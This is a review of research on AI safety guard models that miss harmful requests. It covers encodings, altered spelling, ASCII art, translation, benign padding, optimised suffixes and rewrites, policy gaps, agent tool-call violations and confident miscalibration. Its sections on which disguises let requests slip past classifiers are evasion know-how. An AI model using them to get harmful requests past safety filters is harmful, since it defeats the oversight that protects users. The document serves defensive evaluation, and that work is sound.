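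Young suggests that the guards may have seen the published prompts in training, but grants that the data can't prove it. The new prompts also rely on pretexts far more than the published ones do. Some are ambiguous, such as the paper's example of a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a trainee might well ask. The annotators agreed closely on the labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89), but calling such a question safe is an understandable mistake for a guard that sees only the text.

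Young also found that two guards sometimes answered the request instead of classifying it. Nemotron did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. Because p depends only on the two label tokens, software would still return a number, possibly an extreme one, when the guard was about to write neither label.

Young recorded only labels, not probabilities. Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8% when Young replaced its instructions with those of other guards, which weakly suggests that not many of its errors were close calls. Different instructions would probably have flipped some close calls, although flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall accuracy.

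Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, report scores for a filter that converts a prompt into a vector with a small embedding model and then classifies the vector. The filter isn't a language-model guard, so it may behave differently from one. They tested it on 60 harmful requests modelled on an attack called DrAttack and set in research or teaching scenarios. At its default threshold of 0.25, the filter missed all 60.

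The exact scores are uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. One passage puts most of the scores between 0.019 and 0.023, but the reported mean is 0.05, and the results at different thresholds imply that all 60 lie between 0.03 and 0.07. Whichever figures are correct, the filter labelled every request safe with a confidence of at least 0.93, which makes each one a confident miss by the 0.9 standard.

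It's less clear whether the disguised requests still scored higher than harmless prompts. Ahmed and colleagues report a maximum score of 0.027 among 2,000 harmless prompts, but they also report a precision of 95.2% for the same classifier at the 0.25 threshold, which implies that roughly one harmless prompt in twenty scored above 0.25. They didn't put harmless requests in the same research and teaching scenarios, so the framing could explain even a clear gap between disguised requests and harmless prompts.

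### Encodings and altered characters

An encoding rewrites text in another form. Base64 turns it into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and ROT13 swaps each letter for another. A guard that can't decode the text can't recognise the harmful words in it, though the encoding itself is easy to spot.

The systems in BELLS-O differed widely in how they handled encoded requests. GPT-5.2 flagged 94% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, so it evidently decoded the content. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 99.5% of the harmful requests but also 92% of the harmless ones, seemingly because of the encoding itself. (Some of those flags may come from the provider's own filter, since Waibl and colleagues count a blocked request as a harmful verdict.) GPT-5 mini flagged 29% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged nothing.

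In the older BELLS study, LLM Guard also detected 0% of Base64 prompts. Its overall detection rate of 79.9% on disguised prompts is consistent with this. Mariaccia and colleagues give altered text a weight of about 19% in that rate, so a detector that caught every story and every machine-written rewrite but no altered text would score about 81%.

Ahmed and colleagues tested 100 encoded harmful prompts on a filter that normally decodes Base64 before classifying. With decoding on, the filter caught them all, but with fairly low confidence (a mean p of 0.63). With decoding off, it caught 7% and the mean p fell to 0.09. That mean implies an average confidence of at least 0.91, so the filter labeled most of the undecoded prompts safe with high confidence.

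Detection also depends on whether the model can read the text in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), which tests probes, small classifiers that run on a language model's internal activations. After the researchers trained the underlying model to decode five character-level ciphers, the probes separated enciphered harmful text from harmless text with an AUROC of 98.85%, without being retrained. *DoubtProbe* (2026) argues that guards trained on collected attacks remain fragile when the meaning is hard to recover.

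Altered spelling is a milder disguise that changes the words most likely to trigger a filter and leaves the rest readable. The general models missed only 9% of these requests, about the same as for encodings, while the detectors missed 62%.

Seventeen of the 19 systems caught less than half of the prompts written in ASCII art, which draws the letters of the request with other characters. The other two, LLM Guard and PIGuard, caught 100% and 90%, but they also flagged 100% and 88% of the harmless ASCII art prompts. The general models flagged almost none of the harmless ones either, so "safe" seems to be their default for text they can't read. BELLS-O doesn't report confidence scores for these prompts, but Ahmed and colleagues' result suggests that such a default can come with high confidence.

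### Less common languages

Translating a prompt keeps its meaning but replaces the familiar words. A safety classifier's ability to recognise harm in the translation depends on how well its underlying model handles the language and whether its safety training carries over to it.

Translation was the hardest disguise for the general models in BELLS-O after ASCII art. They missed about 20% of the translated requests, and their median false-alarm rate was zero. Individually, GPT-5 nano caught 89%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 63%, and Ministral 14B caught 39%. The detectors mostly missed these prompts, and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 caught less than 1%.

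Some of these misses may be faults in the test. Waibl and colleagues used a language model for the translations and discarded 74 that still failed their quality check after five attempts, so some that passed may be clumsy or vague. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of encoded attacks that include classical Chinese, had a different problem. The model meant to encode the harmful requests refused a substantial minority of them, and its refusal messages went into the dataset instead. If a benchmark treats those messages as harmful, it would count a miss when a guard correctly labels one safe.

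*SoK* (2025), a survey and comparison of guardrails, includes 315 harmful prompts in Bengali. It counts an attack as successful only if the prompt gets past the guardrail and the chat model then gives a harmful answer. The attack success rate is therefore not the guardrail's miss rate, because it excludes harmful prompts that the guardrail passed but the model refused. None of these studies reports scores by language. A guardrail could have low confidence because the words are unfamiliar, or high confidence because it detects no sign of harm, and the labels don't show which.

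### Long benign padding

Padding surrounds the harmful request with harmless material, such as a list of questions about cooking or gardening. The request stays intact and readable, but it makes up a small part of the text.

Most of the general models missed only around 10% of the harmful requests, but results for a few depended heavily on where the request appeared. Mistral Large 3 caught 88% when the request came at the end and 32% when it came earlier. PIGuard and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 caught less than 7% in either position. They also flagged 5% or fewer of the harmless versions, so they seem to have classified the whole text as ordinary. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 92% but flagged 41% to 49% of the harmless versions.

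None of these studies gives scores for padded prompts, and the comparison by prompt length from Liu and colleagues doesn't isolate padding.

### Machine-optimised text

Suffix attacks such as GCG leave the original request in plain words. Other automated attacks use a second language model to rewrite the whole request as fluent prose, which leaves far less for a guard to recognise.

Suffixes do little to hide a request from a model that classifies prompts by meaning. The general models in BELLS-O missed 9% of these prompts and raised almost no false alarms. The dedicated detectors missed 90%, even though they were built to spot attacks, and LLM Guard caught less than 1%. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, the filter caught all 60 prompts with suffixes. These prompts had a mean p of 0.79, the highest of the three attack types.

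Both tests used an easier version of the attack. Waibl and colleagues included typical suffix patterns but didn't run the search that produces a real suffix, because its results are tied to a particular target model. Ahmed and colleagues describe their suffixes as things like repeated punctuation and bracketed noise. WildGuard probably had middling confidence on the attacked prompts of Liu and colleagues, some of which came from real searches. That would fit a suffix that weakens the signal without removing it.

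Fluent rewrites seem more dangerous, though the evidence is limited. BELLS has only 60 harmful prompts of this kind, and Mariaccia and colleagues note that the general models did poorly on them. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), a model summarises its intended answer and then checks the summary. The check wrongly passed 8% of prompts from one rewriting attack, 0.3% from a nested-fiction attack and none of the plain requests.

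All these attacks target the chat model, so any effect on the guard is a side effect. An attacker who could see the guard's score could search directly for text that lowers it. How confidently the guard misclassified that text as safe would then depend mainly on whether the attacker stopped just below the threshold or kept lowering the score.

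## What happens when the harm itself is unfamiliar

A guard model can also miss an undisguised harmful request because the harm is outside its policy or rare in its training data. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items in six public datasets and that ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Some of these misses occurred because the guard's policy and the test define harm differently. The clearest evidence of real classifier error comes from web security. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) kept one type of attack out of a detector's training, and the detector then gave 37% to 60% of those attacks a probability below 0.05.

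### Why an uncovered harm tends to come out as "safe"

Most guards have only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", and no label for a harm their policy doesn't cover. The two probabilities add up to 1, so if an unfamiliar harm does little to raise the probability of "unsafe", most of the probability goes to "safe", and the score can match that of a harmless request, such as one for a recipe.

Some classifiers make this default explicit. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, trained small models that score seven harm categories separately. The models return "safe" whenever no category's score reaches 0.5, so "safe" means only that the text matched none of those categories.

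Training data can strengthen a classifier's default to "safe". About 68% of the prompts in that study's training data are labelled safe, and the rarest harm, self-harm, has only about 1,300 examples. The researchers normally gave rare categories extra weight in training. When they trained one of their smallest networks without this weighting, it caught 26% of harmful prompts instead of 49%, and its F1 on self-harm fell from 0.57 to 0.20.

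Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to answer "safe" when the supplied policy omits a harm, but a guard can be trained to report the harm instead. *ProGuard* (2025) describes a guard trained to report a risk outside the policy, and suggest a name for it, when the matching category had been deleted. Its developers then tested models by removing half the categories from several policies and asking whether each unsafe item fitted a remaining category. On the three text datasets, the larger ProGuard model had an F1 of 57% to 68%, against 17% to 36% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. The two general models tended to assign items to categories that didn't fit, though a filter would still block those items.

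A "safe" label can also be correct under the guard's own policy, or count as a miss only because the test's label is doubtful. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes another guard, presents its harm categories as one deployment's policy, not a general definition of harm. Harmful content gets through whether the policy omits a harm or the classifier misses one the policy names, but the remedies differ. An operator can fix an omission by choosing a guard with a broader policy, while a classifier error calls for better training.

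### Dedicated guards on a broad mix of harms

Safety-Flag, which Hu released in July 2026, takes about 200 items from each of seven public datasets. The datasets are BeaverTails (prompts and replies covering 14 kinds of harm), XSTest, WildGuardMix, the Aegis dataset, ToxiChat (offensive dialogue), ToxiGen (statements about social groups) and Ethics (descriptions of moral and immoral actions). Hu converted all their labels to either "flag" or "don't flag". Roughly half of the items are harmful, so a system can't score well just by flagging everything.

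Hu compared four guards with six general-purpose models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The comparison leaves out the Ethics dataset because content guards aren't built to judge whether an action is moral. The figures below are averages over the other six datasets, in percent.

| System | Missed harms | False alarms | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5 | 4.8 | 15.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 13.1 | 9.2 |
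| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2 | 3.8 | 17.8 |
| Aegis 7B | 16.7 | 18.7 | 7.6 |
| General models (average) | 18.2 | 32.9 | 20.5 |

All four guards had fewer false alarms and a lower ECE than the average general model. WildGuard and Aegis had each trained on data that overlaps with one test set, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, since the guards' average ECE was still only 13% without those overlapping results.

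However, one weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, makes the general average look worse. It flagged about 82% of the harmless items in these six datasets. Hu's figures for the other five models give an average false-alarm rate of about 23% and ECE of about 17%. All four guards still have fewer false alarms than this average, but ShieldGemma's ECE is no longer better. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma have the fewest false alarms partly because they seldom flag anything.

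ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, and Hu notes that the model missed most of the harms in BeaverTails. But BeaverTails can't explain all of the model's 50.2% average miss rate across the six datasets. Even if ShieldGemma had missed every harmful item in BeaverTails, it would still have had to miss an average of 40% on the other five. One of the five is ToxiGen, whose harmful items are hateful statements about groups, which the policy covers. Others include harms that the policy omits, so the averages don't show how much of the 50.2% is due to harms outside the policy.

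WildGuard's results suggest that a guard of similar size can recognise most of the harmful items. Even if all its misses were outside the one dataset that overlaps with its training, it missed only about 13% of the harmful items in the other five.

Llama Guard 3 has a wider policy than ShieldGemma, but mismatch probably affects its result too. Its categories follow a hazard list from the industry group MLCommons. The list has no category for merely offensive language, so it may not cover some of the harmful items in ToxiChat. Other comparisons have the same problem. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which tests 14 guards on 79,331 samples, includes profanity among its eight kinds of harm, so a guard whose policy allows ordinary swearing would lose marks for following it.

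Doubtful labels probably explain less. Hu had two language models relabel 150 items, 25 from each dataset except ToxiGen, and they mostly agreed with the original labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.89 and 0.87). Agreement was weakest on Aegis (0.68 and 0.61), where about four or five of the 25 labels were disputed. The two models agreed closely with each other on those items (0.91), so some of the Aegis labels may well be wrong. But even if every disputed item were harmless and labelled harmful, correcting labels at that rate would change a guard's average miss rate by only about 7 percentage points.

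Hu's paper reports the guards' scores only through summary measures such as ECE. It splits calibration by class for the general models but not for the guards, so it doesn't show how confident the guards were about the harms they missed. But the released data includes each guard's verdict and confidence on every item.

### Harmful advice and the limits of a category

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues found one kind of harm that none of the models they tested recognised well. The models ranged from a network with 4 million parameters to Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion. They had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 public prompts, then trained smaller models to reproduce its labels (distillation). They tested all the models on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts, using the source datasets' labels rather than Llama Guard's.

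The models correctly classified about 14% of the prompts labelled "harmful advice" (recall of about 0.14). They labelled most of the rest "safe" and some "illicit acts".

The share of harmful advice blocked must be higher than 14%, because a filter also blocks prompts that it puts in the wrong harm category. Across all kinds of harm, Llama Guard 3 blocked 73.6% of the harmful prompts, and the two largest distilled models blocked 70.8% and 77.1%.

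The researchers blame the category's definition, which extends an MLCommons hazard (harmful medical, legal or financial advice) to include other harm that takes the form of advice. They argue that the added part is hard to distinguish from both ordinary advice and instructions for a crime. Because models of very different sizes all failed, they conclude that size isn't the problem.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because the smaller models learned from Llama Guard 3's labels. They would probably inherit its blind spots whatever the cause, so their failures aren't independent evidence. (The researchers themselves warn that such blind spots carry over.)

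A different comparison in the same paper better supports the view that much of the failure is policy mismatch. Llama Guard 3 was tested on added harms for which it had no category. On the part of the test that uses MLCommons' own prompts, where "harmful advice" has only its narrower meaning, its F1 for the category was 0.42, slightly better than for sensitive information (0.39) or illicit acts (0.38). On the full test set, its F1 for harmful advice was about 0.20. The comparison is rough because F1 also depends on the mix of prompts.

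Some of the test labels may also be wrong, because the researchers converted each dataset's categories into their own seven without checking the result against human judgement. Silent passes also occur with familiar harms. The category models most often mislabelled as safe was hate and defamation, which guard policies commonly cover. The paper uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 for all these results and gives no distribution of scores, so readers can't tell whether the models were confident when they missed.

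### A content guard on agent instructions

An AI agent can do harm through an action that contains no harmful language. Sending a file to an outside address may be what the user wants, or it may be theft. Ray (2026) tested whether Llama Guard 3 8B could recognise violations of this kind in *What Can Be Enforced?*.

On a curated set of 60 tool calls, Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted actions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, it missed 46% and wrongly blocked 10%. The rate of wrongful blocks was almost the same, so a generally more permissive guard doesn't explain the extra misses.

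The AgentDojo figure is imprecise because the test had only 35 violations and 97 permitted tasks. The guard missed 16 of the 35 violations (46%), with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. It also received only short instructions, without the surrounding conversation or tool output, so the test didn't measure how well it monitors an agent at work.

The labels are disputable too. AgentDojo's permitted tasks come from users, and its violations are goals that an attacker wants to plant in the agent's input. The label therefore depends on who gave the instruction, which may not be clear from the text. Models from seven vendors agreed with one another more than with these labels. Ray takes this as a sign, though not proof, that the labels don't match the judges' task.

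Ray also tested how much the source of an instruction matters, using 123 pairs of agent actions with identical text. In each pair, the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that sees only the action can do no better than chance, or 50%. With the source visible, a 7-billion-parameter general model gave the tool-output version the higher risk score in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half, but a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 56.1%.

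Llama Guard 3's policy isn't designed to make this distinction. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) lists the 13 categories used by the model's vision version, which include violent crimes, privacy and specialised advice. None of them covers whether the person giving an instruction has the authority to do so. Ray likewise concludes that a policy about harmful content carries over only partly to agents.

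Eleven general models did better on the same 35 goals. Ray asked them directly about violations of security, privacy, authorisation and financial controls, and with a risk-score cutoff of 0.5 they missed between 11% and 29% of the goals. They may have blocked more permitted tasks at that cutoff, but the result suggests that the text of many goals contains warning signs, and that part of Llama Guard's 46% miss rate comes from applying a policy that doesn't cover such violations. Llama Guard 3 gave only a safe or unsafe verdict in these tests, so its confidence on the violations it missed is unknown.

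### Attack types left out of training

Kisielewicz and colleagues studied models that screen web requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) rather than chatbot conversations. Their experiment separates unfamiliarity from policy mismatch better than the guard studies do, and they report the models' scores. Each model scores a request by estimating the probability that it is an attack. The system closes requests with low scores and escalates the rest for a closer look.

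The researchers inserted known attack strings into recordings of real browsing. They removed one of seven attack families at a time from the data used to train the models, adjust their probabilities and set thresholds, then tested the models on that family. The task was to detect any attack, so a narrow policy can't explain why a model missed a family. The labels are fairly reliable because the researchers knew which requests they had altered, although some attack strings may have had no effect where they were inserted.

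The worst results were for path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files outside the folder a website is meant to serve. The table shows the percentage of the same traversal requests that each model escalated, with and without other traversal examples in its training. The thresholds allowed about 5% of harmless requests to be escalated too.

| Trained detector | Traversal in training | Traversal left out |
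|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 99.8 | 55.4 |
| Laya, fine-tuned | 99.3 | 31.1 |
| Model of short character sequences | 97.3 | 2.1 |

Many of the misses were confident. The researchers trained ModernBERT, a language model with 149 million parameters, ten times on data without traversal attacks. Depending on the run, it gave 37% to 60% of the traversal attacks a probability below 0.05, so its confidence in the wrong label was above 0.95. In all ten runs, it escalated at least 98.4% of the attacks from familiar families, so a test on known attacks would not have revealed these misses.

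The size of the problem varied by attack family. In the three main runs, ModernBERT gave a probability below 0.05 to an average of 56% of traversal attacks but only 3% of cross-site scripting attacks, which plant code in a web page. For Log4Shell, an attack on a widely used logging library, the share ranged from 12% to 51% over seven runs.

Results for Laya, a model with 421 million parameters, suggest that fine-tuning produced the confident misses. After fine-tuning on the other families, Laya gave 76% of the traversal attacks a probability below 0.05. Without fine-tuning, it gave none of them a probability that low, but it was much worse at telling attacks from ordinary requests.

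ModernBERT still ranked traversal attacks above harmless requests fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.889, even when its probabilities were badly wrong. The only attacks the researchers had used to adjust the probabilities were familiar ones, which mostly had high raw scores. Many traversal attacks scored in a lower range, where the adjustment data contained mainly harmless requests, so they received low probabilities even if they scored above most harmless traffic.

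Two commercial models, Jev and Clef, did much better, even though they weren't trained on the known families. They escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family at the same 5% limit, and their rate of confident misses rose by less than half a percentage point on average when the researchers left a family out. But both may have seen these public attacks in their original training, so the families may not have been new to them. Jev also escalated all nine attacks based on vulnerabilities published after its release, and Clef escalated four of the five based on vulnerabilities published after its own release, but these attacks belonged to known classes.

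It is unclear how far the result applies to guard models. All the trained detectors were much smaller than a typical guard, and Kisielewicz and colleagues didn't test whether a large model fine-tuned on known attacks would make the same confident mistakes.

### Harms that carry over from training

A guard can sometimes recognise a harm that was absent from its training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small guard whose developers removed four topics from its training data. On three of them, it did about as well as a version trained on the full data, but on copyright its accuracy fell to 62.2%.

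The exception makes sense because a request for the text of a book has little in common with requests about violence or fraud. Training on other harms can teach a guard to recognise hostile intent or dangerous subjects, but a copyright request may contain neither. The results include only accuracy, so they don't show whether the guard was unsure about copyright or confidently wrong.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) also found large differences between harm categories drawn from official policies. The standard deviation of a guard's F1 across categories was generally above 10 percentage points. In tests based on the EU's AI Act, adversarial prompts almost never got past WildGuard when they involved prohibited uses of AI, but did so noticeably more often in the less severe categories.

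## How many missed harms carry confident safe scores

In the most direct count so far, a commercial safety judge labelled 30 of 267 harmful replies safe with a confidence of at least 0.93. Those 30 were 11% of the harmful replies and about 30% or more of the ones it missed. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard did about as badly. The judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was only 1.4%, so a low average error does not rule out confident misses. The main doubt is whether the labels are correct. In a separate audit, annotators reviewed replies that the judge had confidently passed and another guard had flagged, and only 13.3% had a final label of harmful.

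### A count on human-labelled replies

The judge is Jev, one of the two commercial models that did well in Kisielewicz and colleagues' test on web attacks. It returns only a probability in answer to a fixed question. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, asked it whether a chat model's reply contains content that helps cause harm, and used the probability of "true" as the unsafe probability. They wanted to use these scores to train another model, but first tested Jev on 1,609 existing replies from the test portion of WildGuardMix, 267 of which human annotators had labelled harmful.

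Lee and colleagues accepted Jev's label without a second opinion when its confidence was at least 0.93. They chose this threshold using 100 separate labelled replies, as the lowest at which at least 95% of Jev's confident labels were correct. A confident miss in their test is therefore a harmful reply to which Jev gave an unsafe probability below 0.07. Jev's confidence was below 0.93 on 19.4% of the test replies.

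Comparing guards at a fixed level of 0.93 would be unfair because their scores are spread differently. The same rule gave 0.99 for WildGuard. For each guard, Lee and colleagues therefore removed the 19.4% of replies with the lowest confidence scores, as if a reviewer had taken them, and counted the errors in the rest. They repeated this with 30% removed.

| Judge | ECE | Confident misses, 19.4% removed | Confident false alarms, 19.4% removed | Confident misses, 30% removed | Confident false alarms, 30% removed |
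|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.4% | 30 (11.2%) | 0 | 15 (5.6%) | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.9% | 29 (10.9%) | 4 | 20 (7.5%) | 3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 5.6% | 33 (12.4%) | 1 | 26 (9.7%) | 0 |

With 19.4% removed, the three systems are effectively tied, since each miss rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. WildGuard had an advantage because its developers trained it on the other part of the same dataset, but it still confidently missed one harmful reply in eight. Almost all the confident errors are misses. None of the three systems confidently flagged more than four of the set's 1,342 harmless replies.

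The paper doesn't give the total number of harms each system missed, but F1 sets an upper limit on it. Jev's F1 was 76.8%. If Jev raised no false alarms, it caught 166 of the 267 harmful replies and missed 101; if it raised any, it missed fewer. Its 30 confident misses were therefore at least 30% of all its misses, assuming F1 was calculated at the usual threshold of 0.5. By the same calculation, the share was at least 24% for Llama Guard 3 and 32% for WildGuard.

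When Lee and colleagues raised the confidence threshold from 0.93 to 0.99, Jev's confident misses fell from 30 to five, or 1.9% of the harmful replies. About 25 of the 30 therefore had an unsafe probability between 0.01 and 0.07. But Jev's confidence was below 0.99 on 63% of all replies, so this range also contains a lot of harmless text. WildGuard's confident misses seem to rank higher among its labels by confidence than Jev's do. Removing 30% of the replies instead of 19.4% halved Jev's confident misses but eliminated only seven of WildGuard's 33.

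The result was similar for a later version of Jev, which had 29 confident misses and again no confident false alarms. Lee and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the harmful replies, such as an opinion, an appeal to authority or a claim that the content was safe. This changed at most 1.7% of Jev's "harmful" verdicts and none of the confident ones, so simple persuasive text like this doesn't explain the misses.

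### Why a low calibration error can hide them

Jev's confident misses are compatible with good calibration. It was wrong on 30 of the about 1,297 replies on which it was confident. That is an error rate of 2.3%, below the 7% that a confidence of 0.93 allows for.

Most of the confident labels here correctly mark harmless text as safe, which keeps the ECE low. But an operator who wants to know how much harm gets through needs the errors as a share of the harmful replies, and the same 30 errors are 11.2% of those 267 replies.

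Jev's good calibration also depends on the mix of replies, as ECE did in Liu and colleagues' tests. Suppose that half the replies had been harmful and that Jev had treated each kind exactly as it did in the test. Between about 10% and 13% of its confident "safe" labels would then have been wrong, which is more than a confidence of 0.93 allows. (The exact figure depends on how many replies Jev confidently labelled harmful.)

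### Calibration by class

Computing ECE separately for harmful and harmless items can expose the problem. *Safety-Flag* does this for its six general-purpose models but not for its four guards. The table shows results for four of those six models, in percent.

| Model | Missed harms | False alarms | ECE, all items | ECE, harmful | ECE, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.1 | 9.8 | 12.7 | 31.0 | 6.3 |
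| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1 | 15.1 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 13.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.5 | 27.2 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7 | 84.8 | 36.8 | 3.0 | 73.0 |

OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has one of the lowest overall ECEs of the six and by far the highest miss rate. Its ECE is 31.0% on harmful items and 6.3% on harmless ones, and its overall ECE of 12.7% is close to half the difference between them. This would happen if OLMo were overconfident on harmful items and somewhat underconfident on harmless ones, since the second error would cancel part of the first in bins that contain both kinds.

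Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, flags nearly everything, so it catches harmful items but also confidently flags harmless ones. These false alarms account for almost all of its overall ECE of 36.8%, so that figure is of little use to an operator worried about missed harms.

A perfectly calibrated classifier can still have a high ECE when ECE is calculated separately for harmful and harmless items. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 items an unsafe probability of 0.1, and ten of them are harmful. It labels all 100 safe with confidence 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, so its overall ECE is zero. On the ten harmful items, its confidence is still 0.9 but its accuracy is zero, so its ECE is 90%. On the harmless items, its ECE is 10%. A high ECE on harmful items therefore shows that the classifier is confident about harms it misses, but it doesn't prove that its probabilities are wrong across all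 the items.

ECE also doesn't show how confident the individual misses were. OLMo has the highest ECE on harmful items, but its errors were fairly mild. Its negative log-likelihood averages 0.73 per item, and 32.2% of its labels were wrong. Even if those errors accounted for all of the loss, they would average about 2.3 each, which is the loss for a wrong label given with confidence 0.9.

Qwen2.5-7B missed half as many harms but made much more confident errors. Its negative log-likelihood averaged 2.44, and 20.5% of its labels were wrong. Correct labels have a negative log-likelihood of at most 0.69 each, so they contributed no more than 0.55 to that average. The errors must then have averaged at least 9.2, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of about 1 in 10,000. These errors include false alarms, but Qwen missed harms more often than it raised false alarms. Its ECE on harmful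 items was also nearly as high as its miss rate, which is the most that overconfidence can add to ECE. Both figures suggest that many of its misses carried near-certain safe scores.

### Overconfident errors across guards

Lek and colleagues measure confident errors in dedicated guards more directly. Their overconfident error rate is the share of all test items that a guard labels wrongly with over 90% confidence.

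The measure counts missed harms and false alarms together and divides by all items, so it can be small even when confident misses are common among harmful items. For example, Jev's 30 confident misses are 11.2% of the harmful replies but 1.9% of all 1,609 replies.

The paper plots these rates against ECE without listing the values. Lek and colleagues' own guard, LLaDA-Guard, is low on both measures, and Qwen3Guard is substantially higher. The paper reports that the other leading guards also do worse than LLaDA-Guard on at least one measure.

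The published Brier scores do put a ceiling on the rates. A label that is wrong with confidence above 0.9 has a squared error above 0.81. If a share r of the items have such errors, the Brier score must be at least 0.81r, so

$$r \le \frac{\text{Brier score}}{0.81}$$

The table gives this ceiling for eight of the guards. The measures are averages over seven test sets, three of replies and four of prompts. One of the prompt sets contains only harmless prompts.

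| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood | Ceiling on overconfident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 | 10.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 | 12.1% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 | 12.8% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 0.104 | 0.50 | 12.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8% | 0.108 | 0.35 | 13.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 | 13.9% |
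| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9% | 0.119 | 0.40 | 14.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 | 15.6% |

The true rates are probably well below these ceilings, because less confident labels, both wrong and correct, also add to the Brier score. The ceilings show that fewer than a fifth of a guard's labels are confidently wrong on test sets like these, but the guard could still confidently label a large share of the harmful items safe.

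The Brier score and negative log-likelihood together give more information about how extreme the errors are, because the Brier penalty for any item is at most 1, while the negative log-likelihood has no upper limit. Llama Guard 3 has a slightly lower Brier score than Granite Guardian 3.2 5B but a higher negative log-likelihood, so its errors are probably fewer or smaller on average but include more near-certain ones.

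Llama Guard 4 is the clearest case. Its Brier score is close to ShieldGemma 9B's, but its average negative log-likelihood, 1.69, is four times as high. An error at exactly 90% confidence has a negative log-likelihood of 2.3, so even if such errors made up 15.6% of the items, they would add only 0.36 to the average. Much of the 1.69 must come from errors with far higher confidence.

It is unclear how many of these errors were missed harms. On PHTest, where every prompt is harmless, WildGuard flagged 23% of the prompts and Llama Guard 4 about 7%, so false alarms could explain more of WildGuard's overconfident errors than of Llama Guard 4's.

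### Shared misses and doubtful labels

The three systems in Lee and colleagues' test often missed the same harmful replies. Of the 30 that Jev had confidently rated safe, Llama Guard 3 missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If the systems' errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about 3 (10.9% of 30) and WildGuard about 4.

Some replies are harder than others for any classifier, so we would expect the three systems to share more misses than they would if their errors were independent. Still, the overlap is large enough to need an explanation. Lee and colleagues describe it as a shared blind spot, a kind of harm that all three systems fail to recognise. It could also come from labelling mistakes. If an annotator wrongly marked a harmless reply as harmful, three good classifiers would all confidently rate it safe, and the test would count three confident misses.

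Label errors alone could remove the effect only if they were common. Even if all 15 replies missed by both Jev and Llama Guard 3 were actually harmless, Jev would still have confidently missed 15 of the other 252 harmful replies, or 6%.

Lee and colleagues' human audit gives some idea of how doubtful such labels can be, although it used different replies, taken from the end of two runs that trained Llama-3.1-8B with Jev's probability as the reward. The audit covered 200 replies, selected in groups according to how Jev and Qwen3Guard had classified them. Two annotators labelled the replies independently, using MLCommons' harm categories.

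| Group | Replies | Harmful by the final label | Harmful by at least one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev confidently passed, Qwen3Guard flagged | 60 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Jev's confidence below 0.93 | 40 | 22.5% | 30.0% |
| Both called safe | 98 | 0.1% (weighted) | not given |

(Jev had confidently flagged the other two replies.)

Only 8 of the 60 replies in the first group (13.3%, 95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%) were harmful by the final label. The share was also low among the 18 replies that Qwen3Guard had labelled "unsafe", of which only two were harmful by the final label, so the replies it had labelled "controversial" don't explain the result. Using Qwen3Guard's flags in place of human labels would have overstated the number of confident misses in these runs seven- to ninefold.

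The annotators' agreement was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21. They gave the same label to 85% of the 193 replies that both had labelled, and disagreed on the other 29. Kappa is much lower than 85% because it discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when both annotators label most replies harmless. They agreed far less on the few replies that at least one of them called harmful. The group of 60 had 20 such replies, and the annotators disagreed on all of them.

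The 13.3% figure therefore depends on which annotator's label is used. When the annotators disagreed, Lee and colleagues used the label of one annotator they had designated in advance. If they had used the other annotator's label, at least 12 of the 60 replies, or 20%, would have counted as harmful. Counting every reply that either annotator labeled harmful raises the figure to 33.3%, but both annotators still labeled two thirds of Qwen3Guard's flagged replies harmless.

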